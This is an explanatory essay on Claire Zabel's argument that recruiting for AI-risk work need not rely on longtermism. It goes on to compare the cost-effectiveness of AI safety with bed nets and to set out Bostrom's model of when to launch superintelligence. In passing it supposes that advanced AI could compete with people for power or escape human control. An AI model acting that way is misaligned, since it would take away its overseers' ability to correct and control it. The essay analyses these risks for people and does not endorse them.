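# Claire Zabel's argument that longtermism is not a crux for AI-risk work

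## What Claire Zabel argued and why

In *EA and Longtermism*, Claire Zabel (2023) argued that people don't need to accept effective altruism or longtermism to prioritize reducing existential risk, and that those who recruit for this work should talk less about both. She was mainly concerned with risks from advanced AI and engineered pathogens. She wrote for readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, who had mostly come to care about those risks through effective altruism and longtermism.

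Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and act on them. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is effective altruism?* defines it similarly. Members have put money and careers into global health, farmed animal welfare and preventing catastrophes. In a comment on Scott Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill defined longtermism as the view that protecting the interests of future generations should be a key moral priority. He distinguishes it from strong longtermism, which makes future generations *the* key priority.

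The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. Global catastrophic risk is a broader category that includes any risk of a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. A pandemic that killed half the world would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if the survivors never rebuilt. Longtermists care about existential risk because extinction would prevent all future lives as well as kill everyone alive, and most longtermists count those missing lives as the larger part of the loss.

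"Crux" is a term from the rationalist community, a neighbouring group interested in how to reason well. In *Crux*, Bensinger, Raemon and gjm define a crux for a belief as a second belief that, if you changed your mind about it, would change your mind a lot about the first. If you think it is raining because you are outdoors and can feel water falling on you, then your belief about being outdoors and feeling water is a crux. Zabel argues that longtermism is not a crux for work on existential risk, because a person could give up longtermism, or EA, and still have reason to put existential risk first.

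### A memo for a retreat

Zabel had a professional stake in the question. She led the team at Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaking organisation, that funded the growth of the longtermist part of the EA community. She held that role from 2018 to 2024, according to her staff profile, *Claire Zabel*, on the website of Coefficient Giving, as the organisation is now called. She now runs a programme there for projects that would be especially useful if transformative AI arrives soon.

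In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, Zabel (2022) reported commitments of about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021, with more than $65 million already committed by 10 March 2022. She described the team's goal as increasing the number of people motivated and well placed to work on longtermist priorities, but the things she hoped to fund also included outreach specifically to find AI safety researchers.

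In July 2022, Zabel wrote a memo for people attending a retreat. She published it on 2 June 2023 with light edits and some bracketed updates. She noted that parts were out of date but that she now held most of the conclusions more strongly. She called the memo a hypothesis about how some longtermists could have more impact by their own standards, and said it was not an official Open Philanthropy position.

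By then other people in the movement were asking the same question. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of EA's biggest donors, had collapsed in November 2022, AI was advancing fast, and concern about AI risk was becoming respectable. Stern (2023), in *Update on cause area focus working group*, described a group that Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger convened in March 2023, with Zabel and MacAskill among its members. The group met twice and then filled in an anonymous survey. One question was about how far the movement should shift its outreach from EA framings to the separate causes, on a scale where 5 meant no change and 10 a complete shift. One respondent chose 3, and the other answers ranged from 6 to 8. These were off-the-cuff answers from eight senior people, so they show what some leaders thought but are weak evidence about what works. Stern also reported that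 Zabel's team expected to spend proportionally more on building up particular longtermist causes and less on EA, a shift that had begun before the group met.

The team later changed its name too. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* lists the old name as "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, cited the renaming and Zabel's post as signs of a general move away from the word "longtermism", and guessed that worries about public relations explained almost all of it. Zabel replied on 29 November 2023 that her own reasons were mostly not about public relations. She pointed to the date of the post's first draft, July 2022. This supports her claim, because the public still believed FTX was solvent then and its collapse had not yet damaged EA's reputation. She wrote that she had moved further since then because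 she increasingly expected powerful AI to come soon.

### The two posts it builds on

Zabel placed her memo in line with two posts from early 2022. In *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"*, published on 11 February, Neel Nanda (2022) proposed reducing the case for existential risk work to the fewest claims needed to support it. Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had just joined Anthropic, thought a recruiter needed to establish at least one of two claims: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, or that biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. Each further premise risks losing listeners, and many listeners are lost when the premise comes from moral philosophy.

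Nanda gave a short argument for each number. Evolution produced human intelligence through an inefficient search, under tight limits on energy and on the size of a baby's head, so engineers can plausibly do better, and nothing limits AI to the human level. Specifying the right objective for such a system is hard. If it outperforms people at important tasks, makes plans and understands how power over people works, it may have an incentive to compete with them for power. His own estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 10–20%, with high uncertainty, so readers can accept 1% as a lower bound while agreeing with him much less. On biological risk, he cited COVID-19, the harm a virus that contagious could do with the 30% fatality rate of smallpox, and laboratories that had tried to make bird flu spread between people. He said this was not his field and offered 0.1% as a reasonable lower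 bound.

The post's force comes from Nanda's own case. He works on AI risk, but describes himself as highly sceptical of total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing), somewhat sympathetic to the idea that only existing people count, and not really a longtermist. He found that none of these views made any important difference to what he did with his career.

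However, Nanda's thresholds concern only how much is at stake. A 1% chance of extinction doesn't show that another researcher or another million dollars would lower the chance, or that the same effort would do less good elsewhere. Nanda partly concedes this in his caveats, where he allows that someone could accept his argument and still justifiably think climate change, global poverty or factory farming is an even bigger problem.

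Alexander, a blogger widely read in the movement, published his post on 6 April 2022. He objected to the growing use of "long-termism" as a brand. At the time, one prominent forecast, by Ajeya Cotra, put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Given that forecast, Alexander wrote, unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know" if you are under about 50. Yet many conversations about it began by asking whether people in the year 30,000 deserve the same moral weight as people today. He thought this was an inefficient way to alarm people about a danger to their own lives. Starting with the danger also focuses the argument on whether there is a high chance that everyone dies soon, which is the question that most needs settling. It avoids a dispute over whether anyone can foresee the effects of their actions thousands of years from now. He made an exception for philosophers,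 who should say they are longtermists if that is what motivates them. He also thought that longtermists and thoughtful "short-termists" rarely differ in practice, and supported this with a rough calculation of what a small cut in the risk is worth in present lives.

Zabel wanted to go further and attract people whose motives have little to do with EA of any kind, whether longtermist or focused on the present.

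### From the old route to a new one

Zabel begins with how many people came to work on existential risk. They started out "EA-first": they cared about others, liked quantitative reasoning and wanted to meet people with similar traits. They then encountered arguments about the far future, and some became longtermists, committed to improving it whether or not they thought they lived at a special time in history. These longtermists came to see reducing existential risk as the most promising way to do that. For about a decade they tried to bring others along the same path, and Zabel grants that a good number followed it.

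Zabel says that many people who came to this work through EA and longtermism now worry mainly about transformative technology (technology that would remake society) arriving soon, and expect to keep worrying about it. She asks what they would do if they woke up with no memory of how they had got there and someone showed them the arguments about imminent risk. She doubts they would invent EA and longtermism as the best way to get other people working on the problem. They would more likely just try to convince people that the risks are large and near.

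She presents this as a "reversal test", after the procedure Bostrom and Toby Ord introduced in 2006. According to the Forum's entry on *The reversal test*, anyone who thinks it would be bad to move some quantity in one direction should ask whether moving it the other way would also be bad. If so, they need to explain why the present level is right. Zabel uses the idea more loosely, asking whether anyone would choose the present arrangement from scratch. Both versions are checks on a preference for whatever already exists.

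Zabel expects the direct route to work better because the old one is "conjunctive", meaning that the listener has to agree to several things in a row. Suppose one newcomer in four can be persuaded to accept both EA and longtermism. The old route then produces more recruits than the direct one only if those who accept both are more than four times as likely to be persuaded about the risk as a newcomer who hears about it cold. That could happen, since someone who has spent a year learning to take expected values and unfamiliar problems seriously may well be more willing to consider a strange claim about AI. Zabel gives no figures for how many newcomers would accept both ideas or how much more likely they would then be to accept the risk, and her thought experiment can't be used to estimate them.

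Zabel thinks the old frames, EA and longtermism, put some people off. Some find EA too utilitarian or too philosophical, while others do not see themselves as do-gooders or feel that the movement's style and social life are not for them. Longtermism asks people to care about beings very distant in time and very unlike themselves, when most people want to work on things close to home. The word also suggests sustainability and remote concerns, which is misleading if the worry is about the next few years. The people she hopes to reach nod along to these ideas rather than reject them outright, then do something that excites them more.

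Zabel would lead with the message that "you and your loved ones might literally die", along with everything you have worked for, because a small group of people are being reckless with technology, and that it is good and noble to try to stop this. She thinks this message is true, easier to grasp and closer to ordinary morality, and she notes that many popular stories are about saving the world.

Zabel argues that people were more likely to need EA or longtermism to care about existential risks ten years earlier, when those risks seemed less likely to arise soon, or at all. By the time she wrote, AI systems had overtaken people at many more tasks, and far more people knew it. More advocates, and more credible ones, had made the case for worrying about AI. COVID-19 had made human-made pandemics easier to imagine, and the poor performance of respected institutions had weakened the belief that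 competent experts had things under control. She suggests more tentatively that political shocks such as Brexit and Russia's war on Ukraine made sudden, large changes seem normal. When she published the argument in 2023, she judged that progress in AI outweighed the other changes.

This history makes the claim conditional. Zabel says that EA and longtermism are not a crux "anymore", and they stopped being one because of a factual belief that the risk is large and close. Without that belief, the moral theory matters again. Someone thinking of their own family would barely care about a one-in-a-million chance of extinction over the next century, while a longtermist might still find it worth a great deal of effort. Nanda similarly concedes that the longtermist premises he wants to drop may be much more important for readers who reject his probabilities.

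Several of Zabel's other reasons concern the EA community itself. People who join EA thinking it an accessible way to be a good person may feel let down when they find it partly elite-focused and far from its roots. Those working on global health or animal welfare complain that existential risk has taken over events they value and harmed their reputations. It is hard for one movement to suit both a civil servant who needs to look respectable and a researcher who wants to discuss insect sentience. Zabel is also uneasy about introducing people to EA in general when she is fairly confident they will end up in one particular part of it. Others shared this unease. Stern reported that six of eight respondents to the working group's survey agreed that much EA outreach plays down its existential-risk motivation to a problematic degree.

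She then suggests why her readers may be biased toward the EA and longtermist frames. These frames are already established, with habits and institutions built around them. Readers came to AI risk this way themselves, so it comes to mind first, and people tend to assume that what convinced them will convince others. The frames also attract people whom readers enjoy being around. Some readers have friends and employees who would dislike a change, and those who gained status in EA through a talent for philosophy may not welcome a less philosophical frame. These biases are plausible, but they are only a reason to think readers might overrate the old frames. They are not evidence that the new one works, and enthusiasts for a new message have biases too.

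Zabel proposed only a "medium-sized reallocation" of recruiting effort for a few years. She wanted many experiments in message and style, including organisations, courses, books, retreats and one-to-one conversations about existential risk, AI safety or the "most important century" (the hypothesis that new technology could make this century the most consequential in history). She was unsure about building things that tend to become monopolies, such as an Existential Risk Forum alongside the EA Forum.

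### What she conceded

The strongest counterargument Zabel could think of was that she knew of relatively few people working full-time on risks from AI or pandemics who had been drawn in by the existential risk frame alone. She adds that this had seemed truer in 2022 than it did in 2023. She also admits that a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work had come through EA, and that many others had come through the rationalist community.

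Most recruits had come through EA, and Zabel says the share is larger than she would have expected even given how heavily past recruiting had relied on EA messages. This supports keeping the old route, and her job gave her an unusually good view of who had joined and how. But it is still an impression, and nobody had tried the direct approach at a similar scale for comparison.

Zabel deals with the other counterarguments more briefly. One is that the movement is still uncertain about the best strategy, which is a reason for patience. She answers that "transformative tech soon" will probably remain a plausible idea that justifies a strong focus on existential risk. Another is that EA's work for the global poor lends existential risk some respectability, though she thinks any advantage in public image had shrunk over the previous year and perhaps vanished. Existential risk may also be an unnatural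 category, in which case recruiters would do better to pitch AI safety or biosecurity directly. She favours some of that, but sees a use for a broader label when introducing background ideas. Finally, some people told her they particularly want those who shape transformative technology to have altruistic and cosmopolitan values, a concern she lists without answering.

In a section headed "Anti-claims", Zabel rejects several positions she expected readers to attribute to her. She thinks recruiting to EA itself should stay strong, because it will continue to appeal to many excellent people. She wants to keep the terms "EA" and "longtermism", which she finds useful for the specific things they refer to but overused. She also accepts that reducing existential risk and doing the most good may sometimes be different goals. For example, digital minds are AI systems whose own wellbeing might matter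 morally. From an EA point of view, looking after them could turn out to be more important than preventing AI from escaping human control, and the two aims could conflict. A colleague who cares only about existential risk would then be less helpful than one who also shares EA values. Zabel accepts this drawback and judges that the benefits of wider recruiting outweigh it.

### Three things "not a crux" can mean

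That example shows that the title is ambiguous. "Longtermism is not a crux" could mean that AI risk belongs among the world's top priorities even if future generations count for nothing. It could mean that people who agree on that priority will fund the same projects and choose the same jobs whether or not they are longtermists. Or it could mean that people will take up the work, and stay with it, without being longtermists first.

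One of these claims can be true while another is false. Fear for their children might bring people into AI safety even if the same hours would save more lives in malaria prevention. The recruiting claim would then be true and the ranking claim false. Two people who both rank AI first might still disagree over whether to prepare for disasters that humanity would survive. Later writers on the Forum have separated the claims in this way. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* makes the ranking claim on its own, arguing that nobody needs longtermism to regard at least some kinds of existential risk as a top-priority problem. In the discussion of *Should we spend a lot of time talking about longtermist philosophy?*, one contributor credits Max Nadeau with the point that longtermism is clearly not a crux for supporting work on global catastrophic risks, but clearly matters to how a funder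 such as Open Philanthropy sets its relative priorities.

Nearly all of Zabel's argument is about recruiting. The memory-loss thought experiment, the changes since 2012, the biases and the proposed reallocation all concern how to bring people in and keep them motivated. She is cautious about action, and with the digital minds example she in effect admits that the moral view could matter. She says that helping humanity through the arrival of transformative technology is likely the most important thing anyone can do, and that neither EA nor longtermism is needed to think so. She mostly takes this ranking for granted, giving no estimate of how far a given effort would reduce the danger or what the same effort would achieve for people who are poor or ill today.

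## Whether AI-risk work stays a top priority if only present people count

Zabel assumed that AI risk ranks at or near the top even for people who don't share her philosophy. One way to check this is to ask what it costs to save a life. On a strict person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count. Extinction is then terrible because it would kill about eight billion people, and the generations who would never be born add nothing to the loss. Someone with this view can judge AI safety research by the same measure as mosquito nets:

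cost per life saved = cost ÷ (people at risk × reduction in their probability of dying)

The world's population is known, and budgets show how much the work costs. But nobody can measure how much a piece of work lowers the probability of extinction, so people have to guess, and whether AI-risk work stays a top priority depends largely on that guess.

Alexander gave an example in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. With about seven billion people alive, a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction saves 7,000 lives in expectation. It costs about $30 million to save that many through the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest proven ways to help people. A project that spent $30 million and cut the risk by less than one in a million would save fewer present lives than those charities could for the same money, though a longtermist might still want to fund it.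 Alexander doubted that this case comes up in practice. He thought $30 million could probably cut the risk by much more than one in a million, and that nobody can reliably calculate numbers so small.

Alexander's figures imply a break-even price of $300 billion for removing one percentage point of extinction risk. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives an average cost of $5,500 per life saved for the mosquito nets GiveWell funded in 2022–2024. At that rate, with eight billion people at risk, the break-even price has risen to about $440 billion, and AI safety work beats nets if it can remove a percentage point of risk for less.

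### Lifland's estimates

In August 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Alexander, Nanda and others had not made this comparison properly. Spending $30 million to cut risk by one in a million is equivalent to spending $3 billion to cut it by 0.01 percentage points. The researcher Linch Zhang had suggested a fund that would aim to buy a 0.01-point cut for between $100 million and $1 billion. Alexander's supposedly unrealistic case was only three times worse than the top of that range, and Lifland thought a factor of three was well within the error of such estimates. He also found it suspicious that people who care equally about future generations and people who don't care about them at all would have the same priority.

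For AI, Lifland started from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. He assumed 30 years of spending, or $3 billion, and took the 1% to be a relative reduction. He used the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate that the risk is 10% over a century. A 1% relative reduction lowers that by 0.1 percentage points, which saves eight million of eight billion people in expectation, at $375 each.

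Lifland's figure for global health was $4,500 per life. For animal welfare it was $450 per "human-life-equivalent", based on a rough estimate that such work does about ten times as much good per dollar as global health. On these numbers, AI work is 12 times as cost-effective as global health and slightly more cost-effective than animal welfare. He still called the options approximately equal, because he thought the estimates were too fragile to distinguish between options within a factor of 10 to 100 of each other. If the AI figure is ten times too optimistic, the true cost is $3,750, about eight times the animal welfare figure. He concluded that a strong preference for existential-risk work may require caring about future people. Without that, the preference depends on debatable claims about how easily anyone can reduce the risk and how much animals matter.

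The estimates in his other rows also depend heavily on their inputs. A paper on biological risk had estimated that $250 billion would cut that risk by 1%, which with Ord's 3% for engineered pandemics comes to about $104,000 per life. The paper called its estimate conservative, so Lifland used a figure about a hundred times lower, $1,000. For nuclear war, he said he would assume the same tractability but used $25 billion, and got $1,250. Using the original $250 billion gives $12,500, nearly three times the cost per life for global health. Applying the hundredfold discount he gave biological risk lowers that to $125. The AI estimate is just as sensitive, rising from $375 to $3,750 if Ord's 10% is replaced with the 1% that Nanda considered enough.

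Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that the first billion dollars might be very cost-effective, but that he expected tens or even hundreds of billions to follow over the coming decades. A new donor's money would be added to all that spending, and Todd guessed that returns at that point would be 10 to 100 times lower. That would raise Lifland's figure to between $3,750 and $37,500 per life. Todd thought that somebody who cares only about the near term could easily prefer malaria nets, though even moderate concern for future generations would make existential risk the top priority again. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy also thought AI risk was much harder to reduce than the 80,000 Hours figure suggested, given the projects available to fund. Another commenter, who had helped build cost-effectiveness models with steadily diminishing returns, reported that in them roughly the first $3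 billion for AI safety still saved present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities.

Lifland also included a row for existential risk in general, at $125 to $1,250 per life, taken from Zhang's proposed fund. A commenter pointed out that this was a threshold for what a funder should be willing to pay. A proposal that GiveWell fund only charities that save a life for $500 wouldn't show that any such charity exists. Zhang defended the row's method as not clearly wrong, but said his numbers came mostly from an afternoon's thinking. He also noted that some of the projects behind the numbers were refuges, which would help humanity recover from a catastrophe but wouldn't save most of the people alive when it struck.

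If only present people count, the AI figure needs a further correction, because Ord's 10% covers a century and most people alive in 2022 will have died of other causes before it ends. The later the catastrophe comes, the fewer of its victims count, and the fewer years each of them loses. This correction matters much less if the danger is ten years away. Counting only existing animals also undermines the main rival, campaigns for better chicken cages. Farmed chickens live for between 40 days and two years, so these campaigns mostly help birds that have not hatched when the donor pays. People who do count future animals have a different problem with the AI figure, because extinction would also end factory farming, and on some views that would outweigh the human deaths.

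Alexander answered that almost nobody reasons this way. He said no calculation would affect how an ordinary person chose between stopping everyone they love from dying and giving chickens bigger cages. That's a fair point about ordinary motivation, but it doesn't answer the question about ranking. He also said that his own longtermism rested on a feeling that extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. That feeling, which Lifland noticed was missing from the original post, is a reason to care about extinction beyond the deaths of present people.

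### The test a government uses

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They compare the cost with the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a government treats as the value of preventing one expected death. Officials estimate it from how people trade money against small risks of death, for example from the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. The lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021 was about $7 million.

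Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They propose a decade-long package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion, and assume that it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because the world population is below nine billion, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying if a catastrophe happened. The package would therefore save at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million per life, saving 181,500 people is worth $1.27 trillion.

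The benefit arrives over a decade, so it has to be discounted. Shulman and Thornley use the highest standard rate, 7% a year, and assume that the government pays everything at the start and the whole benefit comes at the end. That leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans who are already alive, and their share, $517 billion, is enough by itself to justify the package. These assumptions are deliberately cautious, and Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is a better estimate, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost.

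Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument is strong as a case for catastrophe prevention, but it shows little about AI. Of the roughly $320 billion in spending they itemise, about $300 billion goes to pandemic prevention and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. They also argue that the pandemic measures are worth funding just to prevent another disaster on the scale of COVID-19. A government could accept all of this and fund the vaccines and wastewater monitoring without funding any AI work.

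### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to AI alone. He first calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. During COVID-19, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

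In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk, and the danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The risk that remains after spending *x* is

δ(*x*) = δ₀[(1 − φ) + φe^(−α*x*)]

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α sets how quickly money removes it. The person keeps spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the extra safety it would buy. In the baseline δ₀ is 1%, money can remove half of that, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Future generations get no weight.

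In Jones's baseline model, the best level of spending to reduce AI risk is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, and the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Counting future people equal in number to the present population raises the baseline figure to 29.5%.

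The baseline percentages are inconsistent with Jones's own value of life, at least in the March 2025 draft. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The draft values a remaining life at about 120 years of consumption, after discounting and allowing for the ten-year wait, so cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only 0.4 years. The formula appears to count only one year of lost consumption for ten years of spending. If all ten years count, the baseline assumptions justify no spending, because spending a whole year's GDP would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.3 years. Jones still gave the simulation results in an interview that Gilson (2026) published for Stanford's business school.

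The simple version of the argument is stronger. The baseline is extremely pessimistic about safety work, since a year of US GDP is about $31 trillion. If the US instead spent 1% of GDP, or $310 billion, for one year, the spending would be worthwhile at $10 million per life if it lowered Americans' risk of death by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we’re spending now", and agreeing with him requires only modest confidence in safety research.

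### Which benchmark to use

A donor who cares equally about everyone alive today has a harder test, because the same money could save children in poor countries for a few thousand dollars each. Shulman and Thornley don't make this comparison in their cost-benefit analysis, but their numbers allow it. Cutting the risk of an event that kills five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives worldwide, so a $400 billion package costs $80,000 per life. With their preferred figure of 0.5 points, it costs $16,000. The package easily passes the government's test, but saving a life this way is still about three to fifteen times as expensive as saving one with bed nets, which costs $5,500.

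The evidence for nets is also far better, with many high-quality studies supporting their effect. GiveWell estimates that the more than $1.45 billion it directed to its current top charities from 2009 to 2024 will save about 340,000 lives, or one for every $4,300. A donor who distrusts guesses will want the estimated cost-effectiveness of AI safety to be several times that of nets before switching.

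In a comment under *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, Thornley wrote that concern for future people is a crux for reducing existential risk. He said that, on the more optimistic of his and Shulman's calculations, saving a present person costs about $9,000, enough to save two people from malaria or to spare 12.6 million shrimp some suffering. The $9,000 figure follows if spending $400 billion cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points and a catastrophe would kill all nine billion people. Another commenter called Thornley's claim clearly wrong, arguing that if it took a new Manhattan Project, at $26 billion in today's money, to cut the risk by "a mere 1%", the cost would be $325 per expected life saved in a population of eight billion.

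The two figures differ by a factor of 27, and neither commenter offered evidence for the size of the risk reduction. The post's author described the estimate in Shulman and Thornley's paper as "pretty vibes-based". Thornley agreed that any such calculation has to be, because there is little evidence on how much an intervention would reduce the risk. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference, since Thornley's figure is an average for a package that is mostly about pandemics, while the $325 is for AI alone.

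Converting each guess into the price of a full percentage point, as if effects scaled evenly, shows how far apart people are.

| Who | What the money buys | Price of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| The $325 commenter | 1 point for $26 billion | $26 billion |
| Lifland | 0.1 points for $3 billion | $30 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred | 0.5 points for $400 billion | $800 billion |
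| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 0.1 points for $400 billion | $4 trillion |
| Jones, baseline | 0.25 points for a year of US GDP | about $120 trillion |

Compared with spending on bed nets, the break-even price is about $440 billion. For the US government, valuing 330 million lives at $10 million each, it is $33 trillion before discounting. A policy that costs between those two amounts can be an excellent use of American taxes but a poor use of an impartial donor's money.

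AI safety on its own could still do much better than the package. If the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley allow for AI cut the chance of everyone dying by 0.023 percentage points, or about one in 4,400, it would be as cost-effective as nets. Many people who work on AI risk would consider that a low bar. But they can't point to catastrophes they have prevented, and Lifland warned that people who have chosen a field and need to stay motivated in it tend to overrate what it can achieve.

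Newer estimates of the risk probably help the case a little. Ord's 10% came from a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrived. Someone who now thinks its arrival is nearly certain, and keeps the 20%, would double the risk and halve Lifland's $375. In 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the risk above 10% by 2070. Jones cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so expert opinion doesn't justify raising the risk severalfold. The shorter horizon also strengthens the case, because an earlier catastrophe would kill more of the people alive today.

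Low spending also helps the case, since the cheapest and most useful work may still need funding. In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, a 2025 open letter, Lee put US spending on AI safety at about $0.1 billion, compared with a military budget of about $800 billion. The figure is rough and comes from a campaigner. Neither a doubled risk nor a small budget can close the gap between $26 billion and $4 trillion.

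Most of the people Zabel hoped to reach are individuals worried about themselves and their families, not governments or impartial donors. Using Ord's estimates, Shulman and Thornley put the average American's risk of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade at about 1%, some ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. But a large danger to your family doesn't make your own work on it a good way to protect them. A career that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, but would make your children safer by only one in a million. Lifland thought that people who truly cared only about their own circle would do better to enjoy the time they have. The near-term case for a career in AI safety therefore still depends on a good deal of concern for strangers, though only those alive today.

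For someone with that concern, personal fit can determine which cause to choose. Lifland's figures are for donated dollars, and he noted that the answer may differ for careers. A gifted machine-learning researcher might do far more good by working on AI safety than by donating part of a salary to buy nets, while someone with no aptitude for the research might do more good by donating.

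## Where present-focused and longtermist views recommend different actions

Two people can both put AI risk first and still disagree about what to do. William MacAskill raised this in a 2022 comment on Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, which says that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely act differently. MacAskill answered "maybe", but doubted it. He thought any agreement could easily disappear as more money went into reducing existential risk or as the evidence changed.

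### Goals and means

MacAskill wanted to promote goals rather than means, because people who share your goal will switch methods when the facts change, while people persuaded only of the method may stick with it or apply it badly. If you tell people to eat less meat for their health, they may swap beef for chicken, which doesn't help if your concern was animals. The campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s left environmentalists hostile to one of the best sources of clean energy.

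He feared the effects of recruiting people by appealing only to the danger of AI. Recruits who don't care about future generations might decide that the benefits of a well-behaved AI to them outweigh the risk, and push for faster AI development. If progress slowed and the danger seemed to recede, they might leave the field, whereas a longtermist would look for the next best way to protect the future. They might also neglect futures that people survive but that turn out badly, such as one where somebody uses an obedient AI to make poor values permanent.

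Ollie Base made a related point in the comments on Zabel's post. If EA's members had stopped explaining their principles in the early 2010s and argued only that the best charities are extremely effective, they might have recruited plenty of donors, but the movement could have taken much longer to see existential risk as a priority.

AI progress has not slowed since 2022, so nobody has been able to observe whether people recruited by concern about AI's dangers would leave if those dangers receded. The warning that present-focused views could favor faster AI is easier to test, because people now make that argument openly.

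### Bostrom's case against long delays

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. His earlier work helped make extinction a central concern of longtermists, but in this paper he takes a person-affecting view. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

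Suppose people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, with probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Launching now gives people a longer expected life than never launching if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If it added none, nobody could justify any risk of extinction by the length of life alone.

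The choice is not really between now and never. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, launching after *t* years gives an expected remaining life of

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−m₀*t*))/m₀ + e^(−m₀*t*)(1 − p₀e^(−r*t*))/m₁

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Expected life is longest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

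(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 19%. At a risk of 50%, another year of work removes about five percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. At 19%, another year of work removes only about two points, which is offset by the roughly 2% of people who die that year but would have survived the launch.

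Many people care less about years that are further away. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, 1,400 years are worth about 33 present years and 40 years are worth about 18. The long life is then less than twice as valuable as the short one, instead of 35 times, and the 97% limit falls to about 44%. Discounting usually makes it better to wait longer. But if life after the launch is also much better, it can have the opposite effect, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

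*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits for the case where safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year:

| Risk if launched today | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, life twice as good afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

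In a more detailed version, safety work goes fastest just after researchers have a finished system to study, so the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

The best time to launch also differs from person to person. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch. In the undiscounted model, someone with ten years left to live would want to launch once the risk had fallen to about 48%, not 19%. But they may also care about grandchildren who can wait longer.

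### What the critics said

When readers thought Bostrom was calling a 97% risk acceptable, he answered that the simple model shows only under what conditions life expectancy goes up, and leaves out many other things that matter. He wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. He also says that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

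Most of the objections concerned the choice of values. On LessWrong, the rationalist community's forum, the researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that living people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, said that the moral assumption determines the answer in advance. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

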